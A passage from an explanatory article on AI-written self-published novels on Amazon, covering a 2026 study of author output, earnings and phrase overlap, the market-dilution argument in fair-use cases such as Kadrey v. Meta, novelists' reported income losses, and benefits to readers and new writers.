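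Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that AI books may also hurt little-known writers by pushing their novels out of Amazon's lists of related books, because so many AI titles match the same search terms. This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't see Amazon's recommendations, so they can't confirm it from their data.

### Who publishes more

Most authors who tried AI did not start publishing like Hart. The researchers followed 824 author names for up to a year after each one's first book with more than 25 percent AI text. Only 311 published faster than before. Among the 374 with earlier books in the sample, the average pace hardly changed.

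The researchers emphasise that output rose for 287 of the 385 names that went on to release more AI books. But an increase was likely from the start, because they selected only names that had kept publishing. Many of these names also had no earlier books in the sample, so a single further release counted as an increase.

The study confirms that a few people publish very large numbers of books, with some names reaching dozens a year. It probably understates how concentrated this output is, because the researchers could identify authors only by the name on the cover, so Hart's 21 pen names would appear as 21 moderately busy authors.

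The biggest earners made their money from a few titles. The top author name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles in a year, or more than $200,000 per title. The best-selling book sold 80,431 copies for $643,000. These are gross sales, so the author receives less, and if some copies were Kindle Unlimited borrows, multiplying them by the full price overstates the revenue. Even so, somebody using AI has found a large audience for a handful of books, whereas Hart's 2025 business relied on small sales of many novels.

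### Phrases shared with existing books

The researchers also looked for rare expressions that the best-selling novels shared with existing books. To count, an expression had to be at least five words long, appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and be absent from a huge collection of web pages. This ruled out common phrases such as "at the end of the day". One example from an AI book was "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

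In the 50 highest-earning AI books, such expressions covered 45 percent of the text, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text. Among the top 200 of each, the gap narrowed to about four percentage points. The figure was 19.1 percent for novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

Krass describes this as a high degree of copying, which overstates the evidence. The measure counts overlap with all existing books combined and can't trace a passage to any one of them. Human-written bestsellers scored almost as high as the AI books, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from writing popular genre fiction. Someone who has read hundreds of romances will also use phrases that a few earlier authors used.

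Among AI books, those with more overlap earned more. The researchers found no clear sign of this among human-written books, although the difference between the two patterns could be due to chance. One possible reason is that readers like familiar language and models supply a lot of it. The finding doesn't show that borrowing phrases makes a book sell, since more experienced authors may both choose more conventional stories and market them better.

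### Kadrey v. Meta

Dilution matters in court because AI companies defend their training as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Traditionally, they looked for harm from copies that people might buy instead of the original. An AI romance usually copies no particular novel, so courts must decide whether it can count as harm at all.

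That question came up in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025. The novelist Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. Judge Vince Chhabria repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025). But the plaintiffs had mainly argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that they had lost licensing fees, and Chhabria rejected both arguments.

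He ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, writing that he "had no choice". Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI’s Fair Use Defense* quotes his explanation that the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of how training on their books affected the market for those books. He considered dilution a potentially winning argument, and Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* says he gave later plaintiffs a roadmap for using it. They would have to show whether AI books compete with human ones, how much this reduces sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow.

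In the July 2026 study, Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, and her co-authors address each of these points for one market. They quote Chhabria's questions and present their results as answers.

The results fit only part of what Chhabria expected. He thought AI books would do little harm to famous authors such as Agatha Christie but might stop the next Christie from being noticed. The study covers almost no traditionally published books, so it can't test his claim about famous authors. Among self-published books, the better sellers seem to have lost more than those in the middle of the market. The data leave out writers who gave up or never found enough readers to enter the sample.

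A plaintiff would still have to connect the lost sales to a particular company's copying. Pangram can estimate that AI wrote a passage, but the study doesn't identify whether the model was ChatGPT, Claude or Llama. The study also can't show what would have happened if companies had trained their models only on books that were licensed or out of copyright. If those models could write equally popular romances, authors would face the same competition even though no one had used their books unlawfully. The researchers note that competition without copying isn't infringement.

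### The dispute over dilution in court

Judges and lawyers disagree about whether dilution should count even if someone proves it. Judge Alsup rejected the idea in the Anthropic case, while Judge Chhabria endorsed it. The US Copyright Office has also supported it. *Training on Trial* (2026) examines the judges' disagreement.

The argument has moved to New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI. In October 2026, the law professor Matthew Sag filed the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. Sag (2026) calls dilution a "speculative collective harm" that fits poorly with individual rights, but accepts that a narrower kind of indirect substitution might count in some cases. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, supports the plaintiffs and argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on the rulings for Meta and Anthropic.

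Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, warns in its brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). If courts treated increased competition as a copyright harm, a publisher might use that rule against a search tool or research database that helps people write rival books. R Street Institute makes a related objection, that competition is not infringement, in the title of its *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026).

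That objection is strongest when the competitor has copied nothing. A novelist who reads 500 romances and writes a better one owes their authors no compensation for lost sales. But AI companies did make copies, and fair use is a defence to copying. The sales data can't settle whether harm from the resulting competition should weigh against that defence.

### What novelists report

Some authors say they have already lost much of their income. Jess Michaels, who writes historical romance, has released 117 novels since 1999, most of them self-published, and had ten USA Today bestsellers. Her sales have dropped so far that she is considering quitting publishing, according to The Week. In *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, Holloway takes her case as a sign that an established readership offers only limited protection. Her sales may have fallen for other reasons, but the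 drop fits the pattern in the study, where the better-selling books lost the most.

The University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists between February and May 2025. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39 percent of them said AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to in future. Respondents were most worried about romance. Two thirds of everyone surveyed, including agents and publishing staff, called romance authors "extremely threatened".

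This is only weak evidence of dilution. Ninety percent of the novelists had traditional publishers, and the question about income included other work that supports their writing. Clementine Collett, who ran the survey, says most authors rely on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which are "rapidly drying up". A novelist who loses translation work to ChatGPT earns less even if her novels sell as well as before. Such losses can still end a career, because the median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022.

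The survey also relies on what novelists believe caused their losses. Some of their examples are easier to check, such as finding books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Amazon could stop this impersonation without deciding whether to sell AI books.

### What readers and new writers gain

Readers gain if some of the new books suit them better than anything previously on sale, so society as a whole isn't necessarily worse off when existing authors earn less. Publishers may think the audience for a romance between two middle-aged beekeepers is too small, but an author using AI can write one for a few hundred readers and still make a profit. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that readers gained overall. According to FlowingData, they called AI's entry into the market a positive development because the books were selling, if modestly.

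Lower prices are a modest benefit. AI books cost about 8 percent less per copy than human-written ones, judging by the sales and revenue figures in the July study's sample. The average price across all the books in the sample rose between 2023 and 2025. Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay the same fee whatever they read. The novelist Tracy Chevalier fears that AI novels will eventually become much cheaper, and that readers will choose them as they choose machine-made jumpers over hand-knitted ones.

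These gains also depend on readers finding the books they like. A hundred more beekeeper romances don't help a reader who has to open 20 bad ones to find a good one, and readers who want human writing can't easily filter out books written with AI.

Some people who use AI earn money they probably couldn't have earned otherwise. The researchers tracked a full year of revenue for 466 author names with AI books. The top 15 took more than a third of the $25.5 million total, but the other 451 averaged about $37,000 each in gross sales. Most of them grossed less than that average, and writers receive only part of gross sales. Their share could still be a useful income, particularly in South Africa, where dollars go further than in the United States.

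Of the 824 names the researchers followed, 450 first appeared with an AI book, and only about a third of those had another book in the sample during the following year. Some of the 450 were probably experienced authors using new pen names. AI removes the difficulty of finishing a novel for real beginners, but it does so for everyone else too, which makes it harder to get readers to notice a book.
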